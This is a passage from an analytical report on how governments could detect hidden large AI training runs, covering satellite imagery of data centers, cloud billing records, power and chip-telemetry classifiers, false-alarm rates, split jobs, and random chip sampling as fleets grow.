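| Colossus 2, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 27 MW |
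| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 67 MW |
| Google Omaha, when complete (projected) | 904,000 | 395 MW | 14 MW |

Epoch AI inferred the chips at most of these sites from the power, so the last column partly reflects its assumptions about chip types. The figure for Colossus 2 is more certain because the company disclosed its chips.

The comparison with nuclear testing fails in a second way here. A kiloton is a fixed unit of energy, 4.184 × 10^12 joules, so a one-kiloton device releases the same energy whenever it is built, and in the same rock it produces about the same seismic magnitude. But the energy needed for each FLOP falls with every chip generation. Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has improved about 1.34-fold a year. The step from the H100 to the B200 equals about two years of improvement at that rate.

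If this continues, the power that a fixed run needs will fall by a quarter each year, from 26 MW on B200s to about 11 MW on chips three years newer. The run would then shrink in absolute terms as well as relative to the world's chips. If algorithmic efficiency also improves threefold a year, the power needed to reach a fixed capability will fall from 26 MW to about 0.4 MW in three years, far too little for an analyst to detect by counting fans.

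Export controls make a hidden run in China easier to detect unless the developer can get smuggled Nvidia chips. With only Huawei chips, the developer would need about two and a half times as much power as with the chips at Colossus 2.

### Which background matters

The reference run on H100s would use about 4% of the IT power of Amazon's New Carlisle site and an even smaller share of the world's AI power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at more than 10 GW in January 2026. Epoch AI has since listed 96 sites that can together draw 19.6 GW, including cooling. If those sites hold about 45% of the world's AI compute, as its latest estimate suggests, all of the world's AI compute would draw very roughly 44 GW, and the reference run would use 0.1% of that power.

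A monitor looking at images has to tell one 45 MW building from other buildings, not measure the world's total AI compute, and many ordinary industrial plants use that much power. An electric furnace for melting scrap steel can draw around 100 MW, a large aluminium smelter several hundred, and a big paper mill tens of megawatts. A 45 MW customer would hardly surprise a utility, although the utility would know who was paying the bill. Industrial demand of this kind grows only about as fast as the economy.

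Lawful data centers are the part of the background that grows quickly. Analysts have to identify each new one and rule it out, as seismologists do with earthquakes when they look for nuclear tests.

The number of sites grows more slowly than the number of chips, because companies also build bigger sites. Epoch AI found that the most compute at any single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, faster than the world stock. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the most power at any single site, or 2.3-fold a year. Total AI power grows about 1.9-fold a year if compute grows 2.5-fold and efficiency 1.34-fold. If power at ordinary sites were growing as fast as at the largest ones, the world would need no additional sites. Nobody has counted the smaller sites well enough to tell whether they are growing that fast.

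### How much of the stock analysts have located

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database that began with 13 American sites. By 16 September 2026 the database covered 86 sites worldwide, with an estimated 44% of all AI compute.

| Date | Share of AI compute located | World stock (H100e) | Not located (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 15% | 15 million | 12.5 million |
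| March 2026 | 26% | 20 million | 15 million |
| September 2026 | 44% | 31 million (projected) | 17 million |
| November 2026 | 45% | 35 million (projected) | 19 million |

The projected stocks again assume 2.5-fold annual growth. On these figures, Epoch AI tripled its coverage in a year while the compute it had not located grew by half. The unlocated compute probably grew, but this is not certain, because the error range on the November coverage puts it anywhere from 8 to 24 million H100e.

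Most of that compute is presumably at lawful sites that nobody has written up. A government could also add power company records, informants and its own satellites to the public sources Epoch AI uses, so the 45% is a poor guide to what a determined state could find.

Epoch AI's coverage is best for the largest sites because it looks for them first and because they fill more land, need more permits and attract more press. It says it has probably found most of the record-holders from 2024 on, but may be missing many data centers below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city blocks with nothing distinctive about them. The reference run draws 45 MW on H100s and less on newer chips, which is below both limits.

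The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that anyone could find even a large data center from images alone without a prior lead. It considers images better for following construction at a known location than for finding new sites or tracking activity at a site that is already running. None of these works gives the probability of detecting a site of a given size, as seismologists do for an explosion of a given magnitude.

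### Observing China from outside

The best public example of monitoring an AI site in a less open country is Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines the campus through satellite images and public documents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows it building by building. Land clearing began in October 2023. In June 2025 the analysts judged the first building to be operating, partly because they saw coloured streaks over its cooling fans. Turning fans leave these streaks because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above the first building but none above another, which still had a crane over it. Two months later the other building had streaked fans and cars parked in front.

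Four buildings could support an estimated 286 MW of IT power, based on their cooling equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* checks this estimate against the substation, which could supply 304 MW, and the backup generators, which could supply 230 MW. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026, with about 81,000 H100e in total, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2. One of those buildings added 22,000 H100e and 45 MW of IT power. A reference run on the same Huawei chips would fill about one and a half buildings of that size.

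The study shows that outsiders can follow construction at that scale in China with as few as seven high-resolution images. But Huawei wasn't hiding anything. Work started with an official ceremony, Huawei's own documents describe the servers, and a local government announced that another building had passed its completion filing.

The images also don't directly show the chips. Epoch AI inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales and assumed, based on a report about the wider district, that about 76% of the racks were in use. If all of them were in use, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e, which is 26,000 more than estimated. That difference is most of a reference run, and it depends on one reported percentage.

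It is less clear who owns and uses other Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists a campus in the same region at 123,000 H100e but names ByteDance only as its possible owner and user. Horinger, this campus and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei are all large, and together they hold about 330,000 H100e. That is only about 12% of the 2.8 million or so H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies have, including chips they rent abroad.

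### More to search, and better tools

More people now watch these sites. Lebanon 24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports that Al Jazeera's open-source unit used satellite images to follow another campus in Ulanqab as it went from farmland and a small village to a first phase of nearly 200 MW in about 15 months. The developer had publicised that project too.

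The area a monitor has to search doesn't grow with the number of chips. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres. At $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the Federation of American Scientists' price range, one complete set of commercial images would cost about $144 million, and the sharpest images would cost many times more. A monitor could spend less by using free, coarser images to find new construction and buying sharp ones only for those places, though the number of new sites to check would still rise.

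Suppose such a search found every site above 50 MW and none below. The largest 90-day run that could escape detection at a single site would be about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, 1.9 × 10^26 on B200s, and 4.6 × 10^26 on chips three years newer. This limit would rise 1.34-fold a year with chip efficiency, compared with 2.5-fold if monitors relied on a chip count whose error grew in proportion to the stock. To keep the limit at 10^26 FLOP, monitors would have to find sites as small as 26 MW now and 11 MW in three years, and many more buildings look like data centers of that size.

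Satellite detection assumes a single undeclared site. Satellites are little help in finding a run inside a data center that the monitor already knows about. A run spread over several sites would also be harder to find, because each site would use less power and look more ordinary. Epoch AI describes training clusters that span several campuses as uncommon, though developers have demonstrated them at scales below the largest runs.

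## Hiding a run inside a hyperscaler's fleet

An evader could hide a training run in a data center that monitors already know about, among lawful work on the same kinds of chips. The five hyperscalers offer the most cover. By Epoch AI's estimate, their share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, or about 14 million H100e, at the end of 2025.

### Who uses the chips

AI developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use part of their parent companies' fleets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025.

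OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales mix to convert this to 1.74 million H100e. As a check, it also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and got 1.64 million. The last column of the table is calculated.

| User or fleet, end of 2025 | Compute (H100e) | 90% interval | Reference run's share |
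|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 3.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 5.2% |
| Google, all operating chips | 3.42 million | 2.62 to 4.55 million | 0.9% |
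| Meta, all operating chips | 1.72 million | 1.31 to 2.29 million | 1.9% |

OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The reference run would have taken up 31% of its compute in 2023 and 8% in 2024.

The fleets of OpenAI, Google and Meta all contain a good deal of lawful training. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, so research got about 900,000 H100e. The reference run would use 3.6% of that. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a hidden run would have plenty of similar work around it. Google splits its AI compute about evenly between its cloud business and its own uses, and DeepMind draws on both halves. At Meta, about half goes to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, some of which Meta trains on thousands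 of chips.

How much cover this gives depends on who is hiding the run, and from whom.

### A customer hiding from its cloud provider

A customer might rent chips for a harmless stated purpose and use them to train a model. The cloud provider holds most of the relevant records. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), providers already record which hardware each customer reserved and for how long, how much data moved between the servers and to the internet, and how much energy the job used. Some also record how busy each chip was. Providers do not normally look at the customer's code or data, but they have a name, a billing address and payment details.

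*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) called for giving compute providers a formal role as record keepers for regulators. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require AI compute providers to check who their customers are, which Microsoft had also proposed.

The simplest record of a run is the bill. The reference run uses 32,000 H100s continuously for 90 days, or about 69 million GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. The run would cost about $189 million at the first price and $244 million at the second. The slow, efficient version on 5,400 H100s needs about 23 million GPU-hours, or $64 million at the lower price.

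The customer owes this amount whether the provider has one million other chips or 50 million. A little-known company that ran up such a bill would be hard to overlook.

A very large customer could hide the run more easily. The lower price is about 1.2% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and about 0.4% of the roughly $50 billion it has committed to spend in 2026. The provider would know that OpenAI had used the chips, but could not tell its many jobs apart. If a customer's spending grows as fast as the fleet, a run of fixed size becomes a smaller share of that spending each year and so easier to hide, although the provider can still see the total.

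### A company hiding from its government

When Google trains a model on its own chips, it doesn't bill a customer. Google keeps the schedules, logs and internal accounts, and the government sees what the law requires the company to report. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post on measuring training from chip readings, points out that current laws rely on companies' own figures and give authorities no way to verify them.

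Published accounts are too coarse to reveal the reference run. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports its shared AI research under "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own compute costs under $1 per H100e-hour, so the run would add less than $69 million, or 0.4% of that total. Outsiders' estimates of compute are also too imprecise, since the 90% interval for DeepMind's is 1.5 million H100e wide, enough for 48 reference runs.

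A larger fleet helps the evader here, because the run becomes a smaller part of every total the government can see. If the government could read the internal schedules, the company would have to falsify them to hide the run, and the engineers who run the jobs would probably know. But a larger fleet would also give the government more schedules to read.

Sometimes the provider has all the relevant information, but the government that wants it is in another country. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, and the reference run needs about 13,000. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips (roughly 5,800 H100e) in an Indonesian data center, slightly more than the slow version of the run needs. Neither company was necessarily hiding anything.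 But the US government, which restricts sales of such chips to China, has no direct access to the logs of a Japanese or Indonesian provider.

### A state and its provider hiding from another state

Under a treaty like MIRI's draft, a government might help one of its own companies cheat. The logs, bills and schedules would then come from people with a motive to falsify them, so the other side would need its own measurements.

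One candidate is a power meter outside the operator's control. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for sites that claim to run only inference. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, repeating the same cycle of computation, so the site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. The method tracks this rhythm as its pace drifts. On simulated data, with a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false alarm rate.

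Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to hide the training, and only one worked. In its strongest form, it escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, hiding a run this way took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that increase held at full scale, the reference run would need between 62,000 and 117,000 H100s. Nobody has yet shown that it does, or that real meters give signals as clear as the simulated ones.

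Growth elsewhere in the fleet doesn't change the power signal at a site that runs only inference. But at a site where training is allowed, evidence of training doesn't prove a violation, and one run's power pattern would presumably be harder to pick out among several others. The method therefore works best if the treaty requires each country to declare which sites are for training and which are for inference.

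### Recognising training from a chip's readings

A monitor with access to the chips themselves could classify each job separately. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether the readings that Nvidia chips already produce are enough to do this. They sampled nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. None of the nine exposes the model or its data.

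They carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was 98.2% accurate, recognising 98.9% of the training and mistaking 3.06% of the non-training work for training.

This success has a physical explanation. To train a model on a piece of text, a chip first computes the model's output and then works backwards to calculate how to adjust the model. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. An evader can move that energy use around but cannot train the model without it.

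Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade the classifier themselves. Over five rounds, they designed disguises, retrained the classifier on them, and designed new ones. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises it had not seen, excluding those built with inside knowledge of it. It did worst on disguises designed by studying the internals of an earlier version, catching between 43% and 87% of them. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, because the chips have to exchange data.

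These results come from machines with at most eight chips, and the reference run would need 4,000 such machines. Rahman and Tajdari also chose the lawful workloads themselves, so the 3.06% may be wrong for the mixture of jobs in a hyperscaler's fleet. The method also depends on honest readings. A cloud provider can trust its own machines when it checks a customer, but if the provider is the suspect, it controls the software and could supply false readings. The government would then need chips that sign their readings and resist tampering, and somebody would have to build those protections first.

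### How false alarms grow

A classifier with high accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 97.4% of the time when it labelled a run as training, but 62% of their runs were training. If a monitor used it to look for one hidden run among thousands of lawful jobs, a far smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fixed fraction f of J lawful jobs:

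false alarms = f × J

If J grows with the fleet, so does the number of false alarms. One hidden run still produces at most one true alarm.

Google's 3.42 million operating H100e had room for at most about 107 runs of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, or 10,700 jobs of 10^24 FLOP. If the monitor checked 10,700 lawful jobs that were not training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of them, it would raise 327 false alarms. An inspector who picked one alarm at random would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the hidden run.

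The table gives the largest number of false alarms in 90 days for a fleet that starts at Google's size and grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Smallest job checked (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 327 | 818 | 5,110 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 33 | 82 | 511 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 3 | 8 | 51 |

These are upper limits, because a real fleet also runs many jobs below each size and some far above it. To keep the first row at 327, the monitor would have to cut the error rate from 3.06% to 1.2% within a year and to 0.2% within three years.

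A monitor could reduce false alarms by watching a job for days and combining the results, whereas Rahman and Tajdari mostly scored 30-second slices of readings. This would remove errors that come and go, but not those caused by a lawful program that looks like training all day. Raising the alarm threshold would also reduce false alarms, but, as with a chip count, the monitor would miss more real violations.

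### Few jobs are this large

A monitor can remove 99% of the possible false alarms in the table by ignoring every job below 10^26 FLOP. Jobs of 10^26 FLOP or more have been rare. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known at the time, used 16,000 H100s, half as many as the reference run needs. The 100,000-chip cluster that Meta built late that year held about 15% of the company's AI compute.

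A provider could often tell a training run from inference by network traffic alone. In its model of the world's inference capacity, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips serves a trillion-parameter model to hundreds of users at once. The 13,000 Blackwell chips in a reference run would fill about 180 such racks. Racks that serve users can work almost independently, whereas those in an ordinary training run exchange updates after almost every step.

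The size filter has to count total FLOP rather than the number of chips in use at one time. Otherwise it would miss the slow version of the reference run, which uses 5,400 H100s.

But large jobs are becoming more common. OpenAI had enough compute to do three reference runs at once at the end of 2023, and 54 at the end of 2025. If lawful large jobs grow in number as fast as the fleet, the filter will still remove the same proportion of jobs, but the number left to examine will grow 2.5-fold a year. The monitor can't offset this by raising the filter's threshold, because it would then miss the run it is looking for.

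That growth would be slower if developers used the extra chips to make their largest jobs bigger. At 40% utilization, the largest known run would have needed about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Kumar and Manning's median projections also imply about 28 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and 2028, few enough for a regulator to examine individually. But their count leaves out experiments, unreleased models, and large inference jobs. If developers had to declare every large job, the monitor could look first at the undeclared ones.

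### Runs split into smaller jobs

An evader could also divide the work so that each part falls below the filter's threshold. Seferis and Fist compare this to splitting a bank transfer to avoid a reporting rule, and propose a way to detect work divided this way.

The method starts by asking customers to declare their training jobs. For each undeclared job, the provider checks the total number of operations, the number per second and the traffic between servers. If all three exceed set limits, the provider treats the job as training. If only one or two do, it marks the job as possible training. It then adds up the operations in jobs that the same customer ran one after another, and in jobs that ran side by side and exchanged a lot of data. A total above the legal threshold triggers an inspection.

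Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a single job under a rule set at 10^26, so that a run split into dozens of parts would still be detected. They argue that a customer can disguise a run by adding activity, such as fake traffic, but cannot reduce the arithmetic that training the model requires. This makes their test harder to fool than one based on what a job looks like. Rahman and Tajdari are less confident, and argue that the approach fails if customers can disguise training as other work on each provider's chips.

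The low limit makes false alarms more common. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies can afford frontier training, so they expect unnecessary inspections to cost little. But their limit on operations per second is also strict, so that training a frontier model beneath it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP and a three-year minimum, the limit is about 10^18 operations a second, the peak speed of roughly 1,100 H100s. Google's fleet had room for about 3,100 customers of that size at the end of 2025, and at 2.5-fold annual growth would have room for almost 49,000 at the end of 2028. Many would be ordinary businesses whose jobs the method would mark as possible training.

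A run split between providers is harder to detect. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that these providers will share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator. They say this sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacles are political. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also says that providers might notice suspicious traffic, but that detection would probably be difficult without shared information. It describes customer checks and workload monitoring as developing too slowly.

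If the evader also uses several names, the monitor has to work out which customers' jobs belong together. With 10,700 jobs, there are about 57 million possible pairs, and 2.5 times as many jobs would make more than six times as many pairs. Traffic records greatly reduce the number of pairs to check, because they show which clusters communicate with each other.

That shortcut fails if the parts of a run barely need to communicate, which Seferis and Fist identify as the one case their method cannot handle. Researchers have reduced the traffic between clusters about 500-fold, but only with four machines of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist expect that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave noticeable traffic at frontier scale. Their argument depends on assumptions about what providers record and share, and they did not test the method on a provider's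 real records.

### Do large fleets have chips to spare?

Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that computing capacity was scarce, so even a very large fleet may not have 32,000 idle chips that nobody would miss. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times.

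Rental prices rose as well. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, citing Ornn Data figures used by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same two firms but gives 143%, 111% and 54%. Its figures may instead show how far prices were above what normal depreciation would predict, a gap that Asianet Newsable puts at 9% to 143%. Asianet Newsable also reports that H100 and B200 prices fell by about 23% in the first quarter before recovering.

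The shortage isn't certain. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens (word fragments) a second, which overlaps with the 500 million to 20 billion it estimated the world's Blackwell chips could have supplied at the end of 2025. By late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* shows a mixed market in the same month.

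A tight market makes hiding a run harder for customers and employees than for a company's leaders. A customer has to pay the going rate, and a provider that could sell every chip has a good reason to know where each one is. An employee who secretly took 32,000 chips would delay other people's jobs, and those people would ask why. But a company's leaders can give the hidden run priority. Scarcity then costs them about $189 million in lost rent, but it doesn't give the government any more information.

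The run also needs very little idle capacity. If Google's operating fleet was 99% busy at the end of 2025, the idle 1% was about 34,000 H100e, slightly more than one reference run needs. At the end of 2028, if the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, 0.06% of it would be enough. By Epoch AI's central estimate, Google also owned about 1.6 million H100e that were not yet running at the end of 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how many chips were still waiting for installation, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the share of Google's chips already in use runs from 55% to 88%.

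## How much monitoring must grow with the fleet

A monitor with access to the chips can check a random sample of them instead of every one, much as a tax office audits a small share of returns. It catches a banned run if the sample includes at least one of the chips taking part. As the fleet grows, the monitor needs a larger sample to have the same chance of catching a run of the same size.

### How many chips to check

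Suppose that n of the world's N chips take part in a banned run and the monitor checks m chips at random. Each check misses the run with probability 1 − n/N, and all m checks miss it with probability (1 − n/N)^m. When the run uses a small part of the stock, this is almost exactly exp(−mn/N), so the chance of catching at least one chip is:

P = 1 − exp(−mn/N)

For a 95% chance, mn/N has to be about 3, which gives:

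m = 3N/n

The reference run uses 32,000 H100s. With 20 million chips in the world, the monitor would have to check about 1,900 of them. A year later, with 52 million, it would have to check about 4,900. Both numbers are about 0.01% of the stock, because the required fraction is 3/n, where n is the number of chips in the run, and doesn't depend on the size of the stock.

Chip accounting is harder to scale than random checks because its percentage error must shrink every year for the monitor to notice a loss of the same size. With random checks, the monitor needs more inspections each year but not more precise ones. A monitor with a fixed budget still falls behind quickly, as the table shows for growth of 2.6-fold a year.

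| Years later | World stock (H100e) | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance of catching the reference run with 1,900 checks | Smallest 90-day run that 1,900 checks catch 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 1,900 | 95% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 52 million | 4,900 | 69% | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 135 million | 12,700 | 36% | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 352 million | 33,000 | 16% | 1.8 × 10^27 |

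The concealment limit is the largest run that the monitor would probably miss, so it is lower than the figures in the last column. A run has an even chance of escaping detection when mn/N is 0.69. With 1,900 checks and 20 million chips, that is a run on 7,300 H100s, or 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the number of checks stayed at 1,900, the limit three years later would be 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the size of the reference run.

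Increasing monitoring to keep up with the fleet would probably cost little compared with the chips. At one check per 10,700 H100e, each check covers hardware worth roughly $270 million to $340 million at 2024 prices. Even if each check cost $100,000, monitoring would add less than 0.04% to the cost of the hardware.

### Slower runs and faster chips

A sample drawn on one day shows only what the chips are doing that day. To catch a 90-day run while it lasts, the monitor would spread its 1,900 checks over each 90-day period, or about 7,600 checks a year if the stock of chips does not grow.

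If checks are spread evenly over time, the chance of detection depends on chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the number of days, so using half as many chips for twice as long doesn't help an evader. Higher utilization and 8-bit arithmetic do help, because they reduce the chip-days needed. The slow, efficient version of the reference run takes 5,400 H100s for 180 days, or about 970,000 chip-days instead of 2.9 million. The same rate of checking would catch it only 64% of the time, and the monitor would need about three times as many checks to restore 95% detection.

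Newer chips also help the evader. The reference run needs only about 13,000 B200s, so the monitor would have to check 0.023% of all chips instead of 0.01%, and the fraction would rise again with each generation. The monitor could avoid this by selecting chips in proportion to their speed, picking a B200 2.5 times as often as an H100. The run's chance of discovery would then depend on its share of computing capacity, and 1,900 checks would again be enough for today's stock of chips. The monitor would still check a larger fraction of physical chips as the average chip got faster.

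These numbers are for a fixed amount of computation. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a run that reaches a fixed capability will need only about 1,200 H100s after three years. To catch any such run, the monitor would then need about 880,000 checks, or 0.25% of the stock.

### Shavit's sampled logs

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea of sampling chips to verify rules on training. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep detailed enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those weights, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

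A snapshot that no declared run can explain is evidence of a violation, even if an inspector finds it weeks after the undeclared run ended. The logs therefore make it less important to check a chip during the run.

Consistent with the formula above, Shavit concluded that the sample stays a roughly fixed fraction of the stock, and that this fraction has to rise as chips get faster. He estimated in March 2023 that about 232 inspectors could cover the whole world, but chipmakers have sold more than 90% of today's stock since the end of that year. If the workload per inspector stayed the same, 2.6-fold annual growth would raise the number of inspectors from 232 to about 600 after one year and about 4,100 after three.

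### When random checks fail

The formula assumes that every chip is on the monitor's register. Random inspections can never select an unregistered chip, however many the monitor carries out, so the 660,000 H100e that smugglers may have brought into China by the end of 2025 could carry out 20 reference runs at once without any risk from inspections.

If a complete register began today, the 20 million H100e already sold would make up only about 6% of the larger stock in three years. But they would still be enough for about 600 reference runs, so the monitor would have to trace them too.

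Random selection also requires a lot of travel, even though inspectors check few chips. Suppose the 20 million chips were in 625 data centers with 32,000 chips each, and the banned run filled one of them. A random draw of 1,900 chips would include at least one chip from about 95% of the sites, so inspectors would have to visit nearly 600 data centers every 90 days. If they checked 100 chips at each of 19 sites, their chance of finding the run would fall to 3%. With the same number of chips in larger sites, they would need fewer visits. The monitor could avoid these visits by reading the logs remotely or asking operators to send in the selected chips, but then the evader would control the evidence before the monitor saw it.

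The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a banned run. If a check does so only with probability q, the monitor needs 1/q times as many checks. At 43%, the weakest result for the classifier of chip readings described earlier, the number would rise from 1,900 to about 4,400. Adding checks works only if their failures are independent. If an evader finds a way to falsify the logs on every chip in the run, every check will fail.

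### Six layers, and how each one scales

No single kind of check is reliable enough for Shavit's scheme to depend on it alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways of verifying the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Security features built into the chips could record what the chips compute. Separate devices could tap the data passing between chips, or measure their power use and other physical signals. The other three methods, which rely on people, are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

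A monitor has to verify that declared work is what the owner claims and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues point out that an evader will exploit whichever of these tasks the monitor does worst, so that task roughly limits how well the whole regime works.

The six layers respond differently to a growing fleet. Security features come built into each new chip, so they need no extra installation, but owners usually can't repair a flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing today's 20 million H100e would cost $600 billion. By Intel's count, researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024 alone.

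Owners could add taps and sensors to existing chips. The most precise version might need one device per chip, which would mean making millions of devices and increasing production as the fleet grows. Power measurements also have a margin of error, which matters more as sites get larger. At Amazon's New Carlisle site, the reference run would use 3.9% of the computing capacity. If the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the run would use only 1.2% of its capacity a year later, and a monitor with a 2% margin of error could no longer detect it. Baker and colleagues therefore expect such sensors to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

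The monitoring layers that rely on people don't depend on the number of chips. A training run needs staff who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But an evader could use a much smaller team and watch it closely, and there would be even fewer potential informants if AI systems did more of the engineering.

Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest because they need little new technology. The technical layers are much further behind. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around them until there is substantial progress on a long list of research problems, most of which had received little or no work as of early 2025. They found little dedicated funding, with $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider set of hardware mechanisms.

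They also think it is probably unviable to prevent runs of a specific size indefinitely, because chips are becoming faster and more numerous and algorithms more efficient. Instead, they propose monitoring the most advanced models and using the time before others can build the same capabilities to prepare defences. If governments needed longer, they could slow the growth of the fleet with rules on making and buying AI chips, which Baker and colleagues describe as a costly option.

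In a 2025 Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues were more optimistic about the timetable. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. States would install simple verification hardware in data centers and build a separate data center, inspected by both sides, where they could test each other's declarations without exposing secrets.

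Harack and colleagues made their assumptions deliberately pessimistic. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so monitors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, which greatly increases the number of sites. Over five years, a stock that grows 2.6-fold a year would also multiply almost 120-fold. This makes installation a larger task, but factories could fit the hardware to nearly all the chips in use by then before shipping them.

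### Replaying samples of declared work

Monitors can also check a sample of the work that chips do. Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes a way to let data centers run finished models but not train new ones. Recording devices on the network lines would keep a fingerprint of what leaves each group of servers. The monitor would then choose some outputs at random and recompute them from the same inputs on separate servers. A different result would suggest that the chips had been doing something else.

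If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the monitor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the output is false. After 10,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.03%. These percentages don't depend on the size of the data center, but that doesn't mean the monitor's work can stay the same as the data center grows.

That is true of a violation that takes up a fixed share of the fleet, but the reference run's share keeps falling. The run takes up 0.16% of a fleet of 20 million H100e, 0.06% of 52 million and 0.024% of 135 million. Even if a hidden run always showed up in the output in proportion to the chips it used, 10,000 checks would be enough to find it now and in a year, but not in two years.

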